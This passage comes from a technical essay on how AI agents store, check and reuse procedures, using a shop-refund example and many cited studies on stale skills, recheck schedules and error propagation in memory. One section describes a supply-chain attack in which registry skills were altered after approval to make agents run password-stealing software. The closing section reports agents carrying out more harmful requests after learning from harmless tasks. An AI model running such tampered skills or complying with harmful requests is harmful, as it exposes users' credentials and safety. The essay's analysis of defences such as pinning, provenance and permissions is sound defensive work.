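The regression rate for the agent without memory measures how often it failed, on another attempt, tasks it had usually solved. No memory could have misled it, so these failures are ordinary variation. Some of the regression with memory must be ordinary variation too, so 4.5% overstates the damage the lessons did. Wrong and out-of-scope lessons caused 13 regressions with WikiTrace and 26 with the lessons alone. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task.

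In the three text-based benchmarks, the agent gained most from past runs when something had already gone wrong. When it opened a run because of a failed action, an obstacle or a doubt about a lesson, it scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone. When nothing had gone wrong, the difference was 3.7 points. (It also did better in runs where it never opened a past run, possibly because the instructions made it more selective about which lessons to follow.)

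None of WikiTrace's reasons to look back would apply to the Canadian refund. The method is complete and came from a success, no other lesson contradicts it, and every payment goes through. If the agent looked back anyway, it would find Monday's domestic order and have to notice that this order had no customs charge.

### Combining procedures

A longer task may need several procedures in a row. If ten steps each succeed 98% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten succeed with probability

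$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

If the ten steps fail independently, each would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time for the whole task to succeed 98% of the time. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the failures are not independent, the whole task's success rate can be anywhere from 80%, when no two steps fail on the same order, to 98%, when all ten fail on the same unusual orders.

These figures assume that each step is as reliable in the sequence as it was alone. But a check covers only the inputs a tester chose, and in a sequence each procedure has to work with whatever the previous one left behind. Suppose the shop also has a program that closes gift cards when their balance reaches zero. Both this program and `split_refund` pass their tests, but if the closing program runs first, the customer's gift card is already closed when the refund arrives. STRIPS could have found this conflict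 while planning if the closing program's description had listed "the card is open" among the facts it makes false.

Procedures can also interfere with each other inside a model. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and trained each skill as 20 vectors, which are lists of numbers put in front of the input instead of words. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each pair, which turns that result into 66747328. The researchers put two such skills in front of the same input and checked whether the model produced the combined result.

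The study used seven models, four for digits and three for editing short records, and none averaged above 7.6% success when combining two skills in a single call. When a model applied the skills in two separate calls, with the first result written out in between, the averages were between 88.2% and 100%. Two skills that each worked 90% of the time and failed independently would succeed together 81% of the time, so independent errors can't explain the gap.

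A skill can become dependent on the particular skill it was trained with. In two of the models, pairs trained with one skill held fixed reached median success rates of 98.0% and 95.3%. The researchers then replaced each fixed skill with a separately trained one for the same operation. Every replacement succeeded at least 90% of the time on its own, but the pairs' median success rates fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. A new version of a skill can therefore pass the old version's test and still break a combination that used to work.

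Repairing a pair of skills had a similar side effect. When the researchers retrained one skill on eight examples of the combined task, its median success rate when used alone fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and the set of skills. When the retraining also included the skill's original task, the rate stayed between 88.9% and 99.0%.

These results come from learned vectors in small models, and the study didn't test the text or code libraries that deployed agents use. It did include a limited test of written procedures for editing records. With the largest model, text worked about as well in one call as in two for 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different parts of a record. All six pairs in which the order of the edits mattered still interfered. Programs that run one after another resemble the two-call condition, because each passes on a finished result. Several written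 skills in the same context window are closer to the one-call condition, so they might interfere in a similar way. A library of 50 procedures would need 2,450 tests to cover every pair in both orders.

### Whether a capable model would notice

A defender of reuse can reply that a good model will notice when a task is different and adapt the procedure or ignore it. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. When they mixed the right skill with others that were easy to confuse with it, models became worse at identifying the right one, but agents completed about as many tasks. Agents could fail even with the right skill, and they could succeed without it because a related skill could still contain useful steps.

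Stronger models also cope better when a familiar method stops working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes an experiment, based partly on Luchins's work, in which agents had three groups of tools that did the same scheduling job. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning. When the second change was to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns after the change and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%. GPT-5.5 mostly kept calling several groups at once instead of switching cleanly to the new one, which is harmless when looking up a calendar but not when paying a refund.

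Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. This is a more specific version of Luchins's "Don't be blind". On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards calling only the working group, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models barely improved.

Other evidence is less favourable. With outdated traces, the larger model in the ALFWorld experiment still did worse than with no traces, though it lost 17.9 points where the smaller one lost 52.3. *MedEinst* (2026) tested whether models would keep to a familiar diagnosis when subtle details of a case pointed to another. It found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and its resistance to this error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made it 60.9% of the time, more often than some less capable models. Those models date from 2025, and their habits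 came from training, not from stored procedures. But *MedEinst* is the closer comparison for the customs charge, which is more like a subtle detail in a familiar case than a tool that returns an error.

A model also has to see a difference before it can adapt to it. If the refund procedure is a set of written instructions, the agent reads the order and may notice the line for import duty. If the procedure is a program, the agent can pass it an order number and get back "refunded $72" without seeing that line. A more capable model wouldn't see it either, and giving the model the full order every time would lose some of the efficiency gained by using a program.

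The program could do the check itself by keeping a list of every type of charge that appeared in the test orders and refusing any order with a type that isn't on the list. That would catch the import duty even if nobody at the shop had thought of it. It is safer than a rule against customs charges, which would stop the Canadian refund but not the next unexpected kind of order. The program would also refuse some harmless orders, such as one with a new charge for gift wrapping, and the agent would have to work those out from scratch. At the earlier prices, where each use of the program saves $0.35, refusing 3% of orders would cost the shop about one cent per refund on average.

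## What changes after a procedure has been checked

If the payment service switches from dollars to cents, `split_refund` will pay out a hundred times too much, even though its code hasn't changed and the check covered that kind of order. Premise 4, that nothing relevant has changed since the check, will then be false. A procedure is stale if it was right when someone checked it and has since become wrong.

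The change that makes it wrong can come from four places.

| What changes | Example at the shop | Where the change would show |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | The shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 | In the shop's policy |
| The model that reads the procedure | A newer model stops confirming refunds in writing | In what the agent does |
| The procedure itself | A coding agent edits the program to make it faster | In the program's version number |
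| Files and links the procedure depends on | A new release of a code library rounds sums differently | In the library's version number |

If the harness compares only the version number of `split_refund` with the one recorded when it was checked, it will detect an edit to the program but not the other changes.

### Changed websites and services

*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents' learned skills work after websites change. ASI, the system that turns finished web tasks into Python functions, completed 53.65% of tasks on the original sites and 41.84% on changed ones. When the changes also affected whether an action was possible when the agent tried it, ASI completed 15.79%.

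Three other methods declined similarly. Across the methods, the success rate fell from 41% to 35% when the changes affected how pages looked, and to 19% when they affected which actions were possible. The share of skill calls that failed rose from 10% to 17% with the first kind of change and to 28% with the second. The extra failed calls suggest that stale skills explain part of the drop in success, but the changed sites may also be harder for an agent without skills.

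Wang and colleagues, who developed ASI, had found a milder effect when they moved its functions from simulated websites to real ones. They gave the agent ten information-seeking tasks on each of three sites.

| | Target | Reddit | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 80.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Functions from the simulated sites | 90.0% | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| The same, with updates on the new site | 90.0% | 76.7% | 93.3% |

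The agent usually recognised which functions no longer worked, such as the one for sorting products, and rarely tried to use them. Letting it update its functions didn't raise the success rate and saved less than half a step per task. These figures are rough because there were so few tasks. The gain on Target amounts to about one task.

The agent could avoid the sorting function because it could see that the page was different. When the shop cuts its refund period to 14 days, the agent has no such clue. A stored procedure with the old limit will still refund a customer on day 20, and the payment will go through without an error. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) describes the same problem for skills that explain how to use a particular software project. A system can repair a skill after an error, but an outdated skill may not produce one.

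### A different model reading the same text

A new model matters most for written instructions. It shouldn't change what a call to `split_refund` returns, but it can change when the agent makes that call.

No study described here replaced the model behind a deployed skill and tracked the results. The closest evidence comes from giving the same skills to different models. Chalef and colleagues froze each set of skills before testing, so every model read the same text, but the gains still varied widely. In the SkillsBench experiments, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Checking a skill with one model is therefore limited evidence of how it will perform with another.

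The problem may be worse if the model and its skills have developed together. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) kept the model and the task fixed and altered the skills, for example by rewording them, deleting necessary steps or substituting a wrong strategy. Agents became more fragile to these changes as the model and skills evolved together. The experiment did not test replacing the model, but a skill library that has adapted to one model may also suit its successor less well.

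A shop can rerun the 40 test orders when its model changes, provided it knows about the change. If its harness is set to use the supplier's "latest version" of a model, the model can change without anyone at the shop doing anything.

### How long to rely on a check

When the shop edits the program, switches models or rewrites its refund policy, it can recheck at once. It also needs scheduled rechecks to catch changes that nobody tells it about.

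Suppose a recheck costs *c*, the agent uses the procedure *r* times a day, and each faulty use does harm *h*. Every day there is a chance *λ* of a breaking change that nobody notices. If the shop rechecks every *T* days, the checks cost *c*/*T* a day. A breaking change occurs on average halfway between two checks, so the faulty procedure runs for *T*/2 days and does *rhT*/2 of harm. Multiplying that by *λ* gives the average harm per day, so

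$$\text{cost per day} = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{rh\lambda T}{2}$$

Frequent checks make the first part large, and rare checks make the second part large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rh\lambda}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{lowest cost per day} = \sqrt{2crh\lambda}$$

With *c* = $2, *r* = 50, *h* = $1 and *λ* = 0.01, the shop should recheck every 2.8 days. The average cost is $1.41 a day, half for the checks and half for the faulty refunds between them. That is 2.8 cents per refund, so checking at every use is better if each check costs less than that and catches the same changes. Each use of the program saves $0.35, so either policy keeps most of the saving.

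The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Best interval | Cost per day | A check at every use pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.8 days | $1.41 | 2.8 cents |
| Each faulty refund does $40 of harm | 11 hours | $8.94 | 18 cents |
| One refund a day instead of 50 | 20 days | $0.20 | 20 cents |
| A breaking change every 1,000 days on average instead of every 100 | 8.9 days | $0.45 | 0.9 cents |
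| A recheck costs $50 | 14 days | $7.07 | 14 cents |

The formula assumes that breaking changes are equally likely every day and rare enough that two almost never happen between consecutive checks. It also assumes that every use after the change is faulty, that each recheck catches the problem, and that someone fixes it immediately. If a fault can do more damage the longer it runs, the shop should check more often than the formula suggests.

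The shop can only guess *λ*, but a bad guess is not very expensive. If breaking changes are really four times as likely as it thinks, it should recheck every 1.4 days. Still rechecking every 2.8 days would then cost $3.54 a day instead of $2.83, or 25% more.

The recheck also has to use whatever may have changed. Tests with a fake payment service would keep passing after the real one switched to amounts in cents, but a small refund through the real service would reveal the change.

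### Watching the assumptions

Software can monitor the facts a procedure relies on instead of rechecking the whole procedure. Deciding which facts matter is difficult. A new release of a code library may break a skill that requires the agent to install exactly version 2.1, but it is irrelevant if version 2.1 appears only in a passing comment.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SkillGuard, which first separates the details a skill depends on from those it merely mentions. Pattern matching finds web addresses, version numbers, settings and similar details, and a language model classifies each one. The model also looks for assumptions that pattern matching misses, such as the expected format of a response. A typical skill has about 22 of these details and assumptions. SkillGuard then checks only the ones the skill depends on, so a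 changed detail in a comment doesn't set off an alarm.

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on eight kinds of change, including moved web addresses, new login methods and renamed data fields. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed, while checks that treated every detail alike gave false alarms 40% of the time. With the best of five models, SkillGuard found 76% of the real changes. But in that test it was given a description of each change and had to work out whether the skill depended on it, which is easier than discovering the change. When it checked 49 real skills against live sources, 86% of its alarms were correct by a conservative count, though that figure doesn't show how many changes it missed.

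Even an imperfect monitor lets the shop recheck less often. If one caught half of the breaking changes as they happened, *λ* for the remaining changes would drop from 0.01 to 0.005. The best interval would rise from 2.8 days to 4, and the cost would fall from $1.41 a day to $1.00, so the monitor would be worth up to 41 cents a day.

An alarm that identifies the broken assumption also makes the repair easier. Fan and colleagues found that a model repaired a stale skill on the first attempt 10% of the time when told only that the skill was stale, and 78% of the time when given the failed assumption and the relevant passage. For changes that replace one value with another, a repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one didn't. A repair that deleted "30" from the refund procedure but put "14" in the wrong sentence would therefore count as a success.

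### Checking at the moment of use

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, checks each memory just before using it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains that each memory cites the lines of code that support it. For example, one memory records that a version number must match in three places and cites all three. The agent is instructed to open the cited lines before acting on a memory. If the code contradicts the memory or the lines no longer exist, the agent should save a corrected version. If the memory still holds and is useful, the agent should save it again with a new date. *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* (GitHub, 2026) adds that memories expire after 28 days.

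These memories are facts about a software project, so they are closer to semantic than procedural memory, but a procedure could cite its sources in the same way. For example, the refund method could cite the sentence in the shop's policy that sets the limit, and the agent could read that sentence before each refund. GitHub reports that its checks take a few read operations and add no significant delay, so a similar check for refunds might well cost less than 3 cents.

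To test the checks, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines. It reports that the agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories. In a separate trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Feedback on code reviews was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. Both comparisons were between memory and no memory, so they show that the memory system as a whole is useful but don't measure what the checks contributed.

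Checking a citation also reveals changes only in the cited source. If the refund procedure cites the policy but not the payment service's documentation, the agent will notice a new refund period but miss the change from dollars to cents. The 28-day limit is a backstop for such gaps, but it would be a weak one for refunds, because relying on a recheck every 28 days would cost about $7 a day at the example's prices, five times the lowest cost.

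*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, a system that records a successful attempt at a task and summarises it at several levels of detail. For a refund, the most detailed version might list the exact buttons to press, while the most general would list only finding the order, checking the date and issuing the refund. If the application looks the same as it did during the recording, the agent follows the detailed version, which is faster and leaves fewer decisions to the model. If the application has changed, the agent follows the general version and works out which buttons to press.

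Each version comes with check functions, which are small programs or descriptions used to decide whether the agent may take the next step. They can confirm that required fields are complete, that the values match the user's request, that a loop runs the right number of times, or that the user has approved a payment. A person can audit them because they are meant to be much smaller than the agent's model. These checks are a sensible way to keep a changed page from leading to a wrong payment. But if the payment service switched from dollars to cents without changing any buttons, AgentRR would still choose the detailed version, and catching the error would require a check function for the amount.

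### Undoing a bad edit

People and agents edit procedures to improve them, and the edited version may be worse, as SkillGen's later revisions often were.

Chalef and colleagues explain that Zep's service saves each accepted change to a skill as a new version that nobody can alter, rather than overwriting the old one. Restoring an old version also creates a new one, so the history stays complete. When one round of learning changes several related skills, the service accepts all the changes or none, so that no skill relies on a change that wasn't made.

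A new skill starts as "provisional", becomes "corroborated" with support from a second task, and becomes "established" once its trust value, the cautious estimate of its success rate, is high enough. A maintenance job can retire a provisional skill that goes unused.

The trust value responds slowly when a proven skill goes stale. After 100 successes in a row, it is 0.96. If the payment service then changes and the next ten uses all fail, it falls only to 0.84, because the formula weights old successes and new failures equally. Ten failures in a row would be almost impossible for a skill that still worked 96% of the time. Zep responds faster. When new evidence contradicts a skill, it removes the skill from the search results until someone resolves the conflict. But if every agent follows the stale skill and every refund appears to succeed, there will be no contradicting evidence.

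*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes PSN, a Minecraft agent that regularly reorganises its programs, for example by merging two that do the same job. It then looks only at three recent tasks that involve the affected programs, and reverses the edit if the success rate has dropped by more than 20%.

With three tasks, one extra failure lowers the success rate by 33 percentage points, enough for PSN to reverse the edit. If a program works 90% of the time and an edit has no effect on it, there is still a 27% chance that at least one of the three tasks fails and PSN undoes the harmless edit. If an edit lowers the success rate from 90% to 70%, there is a 34% chance that all three tasks succeed and the bad edit stays. A longer trial would make both mistakes less likely but leave a bad edit in use for longer.

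PSN reversed few edits. Shi and colleagues counted 4 reversals in 131 rounds with GPT-5-mini and 12 in 180 with a weaker model. Of these, 1 of the 4 and 6 of the 12 followed a drop in success, and the rest undid edits that had broken the code in some other way. Reversals were rare partly because PSN screens proposed edits first, and it rejected 43 of 139 at that stage.

PSN also protects programs that have worked well from unnecessary repairs. After a failure, the probability that it edits a program involved is

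$$P = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(0.6 - V)}} + 0.1$$

where *V* is the program's success rate minus an allowance for uncertainty. A program with a *V* of 0 gets an edit 96% of the time, and one with a *V* of 1 about 21% of the time. Without this rule, PSN kept rewriting reliable programs because of failures elsewhere, and its success rate swung up and down. The drawback is similar to that of Zep's trust value. If the environment changes, the programs with the best records are the least likely to get a prompt repair. The experiments couldn't show this because the rules of Minecraft stayed the same.

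Reversing an edit helps only if the edit caused the problem. If the payment service switches to cents, restoring version 2 of `split_refund` in place of version 3 won't help, because both versions use the old unit.

### Maintaining the whole library

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) treats stale skills as one of several problems that build up in a library, along with duplicates, mismatched inputs and missing checks. The paper compares this buildup to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause work later. SkillOps scores each skill on how often agents use it successfully, how often it fails, whether it has duplicates, whether its output fits the skills that depend on it, and whether it has a check on its result. It then merges duplicates, repairs failing skills, retires little-used ones that have a duplicate, adds missing checks, and inserts small programs to convert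 data between mismatched skills. Fixed rules make these decisions, so a pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second and needs almost no model calls.

On household tasks from ALFWorld, SkillOps scored 79.5%, against 70.6% for the best alternative. Without regular maintenance of its skill library it still scored 71.9%, so maintenance added 7.6 points. Seven other agents gained between 0 and 2.9 points when given the maintained library. Agents that choose skills mainly by searching gained the most, probably because the search had fewer bad skills to return.

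These results are little evidence of how well SkillOps handles skills that go stale in ordinary use. The library was half synthetic, the researchers planted many of its faults, and a plan counted as correct only if it matched a reference sequence exactly. SkillOps also detects faults mainly from failures in its logs, and a refund procedure with the wrong limit would run without a logged failure. The most relevant result may be that the score dropped to 38.0% without the step that adds missing checks, compared with 73.2% without the step that retires skills. In the refund procedure, a check that compares the delivery date with the current policy would catch the wrong limit even when no call fails.

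### Changes that someone makes on purpose

Someone can also change a skill to make it do harm. Here too, the skill that the agent runs is no longer the one that passed the check.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* (2026) describes a family of skills that first appeared on the public registry skills.sh on July 5, 2026. At first, the files were unaltered copies of legitimate skills, so a careful reviewer would have been right to approve them. On July 11, the publisher changed them so that agents would run software that steals passwords and access keys. By August 2, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. This total doesn't measure how many people were affected, because it adds up several related skills, includes installs from before the change, and doesn't count unique users.

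The companies that hosted the skills removed them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. As TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes, removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete the copies people have already installed, so they have to delete those themselves.

Counts of malicious skills vary with the collection and the date. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380 public skills, or about one in 630. *MalSkills* (2026) later confirmed 400 among about 150,000, spread over all seven registries in the study. Three registries whose operators say they run security checks held 262 of the 400. Jiang and colleagues describe a single campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one marketplace. The first two studies counted only confirmed cases, so the true totals are probably higher, and they don't show how many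 of the skills started out harmless. A low share is only mildly reassuring, since the family that Zenity found was a tiny part of its registry and still gathered more than a million installs.

The formula for the recheck interval is of little use here because it assumes that changes happen at random times and that harm builds up gradually. An attacker chooses when to make a change and needs to steal a password only once, so a recheck three days later would be too late.

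### Pinned versions, provenance and permissions

The simplest protection is to pin a skill, which means running only the exact version that passed the check. The harness can store a digest of the files, a short code that almost certainly changes if the files do, and compare it with a newly computed one before each use. Chalef and colleagues recorded such a digest in their experiments so that all the models would get the same skills. The comparison costs far less than 3 cents and catches both careless and malicious edits. Someone who had pinned the July 5 version of the skills Zenity found would not have received the July 11 changes through an update.

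A pin detects changes only in the files it covers. According to Zenity Labs, malicious code appeared on July 6 in the software project around those skills, five days before the skill files changed. Until then, a digest of the skill files alone would still have matched. If a skill tells the agent to download something, the pin has to cover the download too, or the agent shouldn't be allowed to fetch it.

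Pinning also keeps out improvements, so a pinned procedure can become outdated sooner when its environment changes. If the supplier of a pinned refund skill corrects it for the change from dollars to cents, the shop won't get the correction until someone checks and accepts the new version.

Provenance is the record of where a procedure came from and who has changed it. In Zep's service, if someone deletes a recorded event, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable and is sent for repair. A shop that discovered an attacker had planted a false success could use provenance to find every skill based on that success. Provenance doesn't guarantee that a procedure is correct, though, because the false success would have a complete record too.

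Permissions limit the damage when the other protections fail. Zep lets its customers require a person to approve every skill that uses particular tools, and a program can't give that approval. A shop could require it for any skill that makes payments. It could also have the harness refuse payments above $100 and keep passwords out of the refund agent's reach. A $4,000 refund would then fail whether it came from a new unit of currency, a careless edit or an attack. The few customers owed more than $100 would have to wait for a person to approve their refunds.

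## How errors in stored procedures spread

Even with good checks, some stored procedures will be wrong, out of date or used on the wrong task. The fallback for all these cases is Premise 5, that someone or something will notice the error and undo it before it spreads. Noticing and undoing errors is harder when an agent has a memory, because it learns from its own runs, including those that went wrong without anyone noticing.

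In the Canadian refund, the shop wrongly paid back $12 of import duty. The payment service accepted both payments, so the harness records the run as a success. When the next customer abroad returns something, the agent finds that run, copies it, and stores the new run too. After ten such refunds, a model that turns traces into lessons has ten consistent examples and writes, "For foreign orders, refund everything the customer paid, including duty." Under a rule like Zep's, the payment service's replies could count as independent confirmation.

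Copying can multiply a low error rate. Suppose the agent always copies the most recent run in its memory. If that run is right, the agent gets the new refund wrong 2% of the time (*e*). If it is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake 90% of the time (*c*), so a mistake lasts for ten refunds on average. If the harness stores every run, then over time

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{e}{e + (1 - c)} = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.10} \approx 17\%$$

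If a check keeps 80% of the wrong runs out of the store and lets in all the right ones, the error rate falls to about 5%. With a perfect check it stays at 2%.

### Storing everything or only what passes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this effect in three agents, mostly using the model GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take. The third agent, built for the CIC-IoT dataset, identifies the type of attack in a sample of network traffic. Each agent began with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. For each task, it received the one to four most similar stored runs. The researchers varied what each agent stored afterwards.

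| What the agent adds to its memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that pass a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. All three did best with the strict check.

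The model's verdict was less reliable. For EHRAgent, this verdict was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. About 1,780 runs were stored on this basis, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so most of the stored runs must have been wrong. Accuracy was still more than double that of storing every run, presumably because the excluded runs, which never reached an answer, were the worst ones to copy. AgentDriver used an actual model judge, but performed worse with it than with no new memories.

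Xiong and colleagues explain these results by a tendency they call experience-following: the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. Their plots compare running averages, which could rise together just because the memory is growing. A further experiment with AgentDriver is more convincing. When the researchers gave the agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own stored outputs with the correct ones, performance improved at once. When the agent stored everything or relied on the model judge, the gap between the two versions widened as runs accumulated. They call this error propagation, in which a wrong run leads to more wrong runs that also enter the memory. With the strict check, the gap closed over about 2,000 tasks.

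Some stored runs cause a different problem, which the paper calls misaligned experience replay. The agent retrieves them because they look similar to a new task, but its output doesn't come to resemble theirs, so they take up room in the context without providing much guidance. For example, an agent might retrieve a stored exchange of one lamp for another whenever a customer wants to return a lamp.

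The strict check compared each run with a known answer. Xiong and colleagues used it to simulate a careful human reviewer. A shop could match it only by having someone examine every refund. The agents also stored past episodes, not procedures, so the idea that procedures spread errors in the same way is an inference.

The effect may be weaker for written lessons. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered the memories of agents built on 13 models in nine environments to see whether their behaviour changed. The agents consistently depended on raw records of past runs but often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when they had no other guidance. A bad lesson can still do a lot of harm, as Hippo's "N/A" lesson did. The effect should be stronger for programs, because an agent that calls `split_refund` reproduces its errors exactly.

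### Errors that return after deletion

Suppose an accountant spots the lesson about import duty and deletes it. The ten refunds the agent made by that method are still in the store, marked as successes. The next time a model draws lessons from them, it will probably write the same one again.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Unlike in error propagation, the agent doesn't reuse the faulty item itself. The error passes from a lesson to a run, and from the record of that run to a new lesson. Removing the original lesson stops this only if someone also deals with the runs and lessons that came from it.

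Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, is to store no lessons at all. The agent keeps its traces and their outcomes. For each new task it retrieves similar traces and can have a model write guidance from them, which it discards when the task ends. The guidance can describe actions to imitate, set out a general plan, or warn against past mistakes. The agent can also read the traces as they are. It chooses among these four modes by looking at up to ten similar past tasks and giving each mode a score:

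$$\text{score} = \text{average reward} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the mode needed an extra call to the model. The average gives more weight to more similar and more recent tasks. *N* is the number of past tasks considered, and *n* is the number of those that used this mode, so the second term favours modes with few trials.

The researchers tested the design on household tasks (ALFWorld), a simulated shopping site (WebShop) and simulated school science experiments (ScienceWorld), with three open-weight models. Each agent learned from ten rounds of 50 tasks. The table shows averages over the nine model-benchmark pairs, on tasks the agents had not learned from.

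| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 9.3 |
| Traces | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Traces and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions used the model Gemma 4. On ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes notes on its own failures, completed 98.0% of tasks and Anti-Persistence completed 97.3%. On ScienceWorld, keeping both traces and lessons scored 56.3% and Anti-Persistence scored 54.1%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

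Wang and colleagues also compared discarding the guidance with saving it for later tasks, in four combinations. Discarding it was better every time, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. Saving the guidance therefore did harm in these experiments, but the harm could have come from agents reading bad or irrelevant guidance, without any errors carrying over into new guidance.

The evidence for the loop is a correlation. The researchers flagged a lesson as harmful if agents' success rate was at least 5 points lower when they had retrieved it than when they hadn't. In most of the six settings, lessons drawn from runs in which the agent had seen a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged than other lessons, by as much as 55 points. But some sound lessons may be flagged only because they come up on harder tasks, and sound lessons drawn from those same tasks would be flagged for the same reason. The paper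 also doesn't report how many lessons were in each group.

A small experiment with deliberately wrong skills suggests that they sometimes do a model little harm. On 30 AppWorld tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with versions that contained a wrong rule. With the wrong rules, it completed about one task fewer than it did without skills. The experiment didn't track the effect on later lessons.

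### Keep the method or only the evidence?

These results open a dispute over whether an agent should store procedures. Zep and most of the other systems described so far store and maintain them. The alternative is to store only the evidence and work out the method from it each time.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports the second side. The study used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions, revising them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it could solve only about half of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, so the failures came from the repeated rewriting rather than from the solutions.

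The fall from 100% is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved. They repeated the experiment ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles, and the average success rate still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting. Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped puzzles that had little in common, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew general rules from a narrow set of examples.

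Stronger models delayed the decline without preventing it. In another experiment, agents could inspect, revise or delete anything in their memory.

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some of the drop from the best point is probably due to luck, as with the best of SkillGen's eight versions. Claude Sonnet 5 also ended well above where it started. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed worse after 400 steps of managing a memory than they did with no memory.

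When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping the raw record of a run and condensing it, the agents mostly kept it, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. But the researchers don't think raw records are a permanent solution, because they accumulate without limit and are hard to combine into new methods. Reading long records also takes a lot of computation, as the *REM* experiment with programming transcripts showed.

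Raw records carry errors too. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the agents that got worse by storing everything were storing runs, not lessons. Anti-Persistence avoids much of this problem because it is given the benchmark's results on which runs succeeded, and two of its modes use only the successful ones. But in the shop, the ten Canadian refunds would all count as successes. An agent that worked out its method from them each time would keep making the duty mistake, and there would be no stored lesson for an accountant to find.

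Nobody can test temporary guidance in advance either, whereas the finance team can test `split_refund`. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding guidance means losing the benefits of reusing reliable knowledge, and suggest studying when outside verification would justify keeping a lesson.

The researchers tried this once, on the shopping site, by having GPT-5.5 review each new lesson before the agent stored it. The review raised the success rate of the agent that kept lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Approval by a model is a weak check, and the paper doesn't estimate how much these numbers vary from run to run.

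None of these experiments stored programs that had passed independent tests. The results give good reason not to keep rewriting unchecked text lessons, and perhaps not to store them at all, but they are little evidence against keeping `split_refund`.

### Less caution after harmless tasks

Reuse can also make an agent less careful, even when nobody is attacking it and every item in its memory is accurate. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated home, and then gave them harmful requests. In all 21 comparisons (seven models, each tested on three sets of requests), the agents carried out more of the harmful requests with this experience than without it, by 1.8 to 14 points.

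A longer prompt can by itself change how a model behaves, so the researchers also tested agents whose prompts had the same amount of extra text, but with more detailed instructions instead of past experience. The table shows the share of harmful browser requests that each agent carried out.

| Model | Before learning | With past experience | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
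| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

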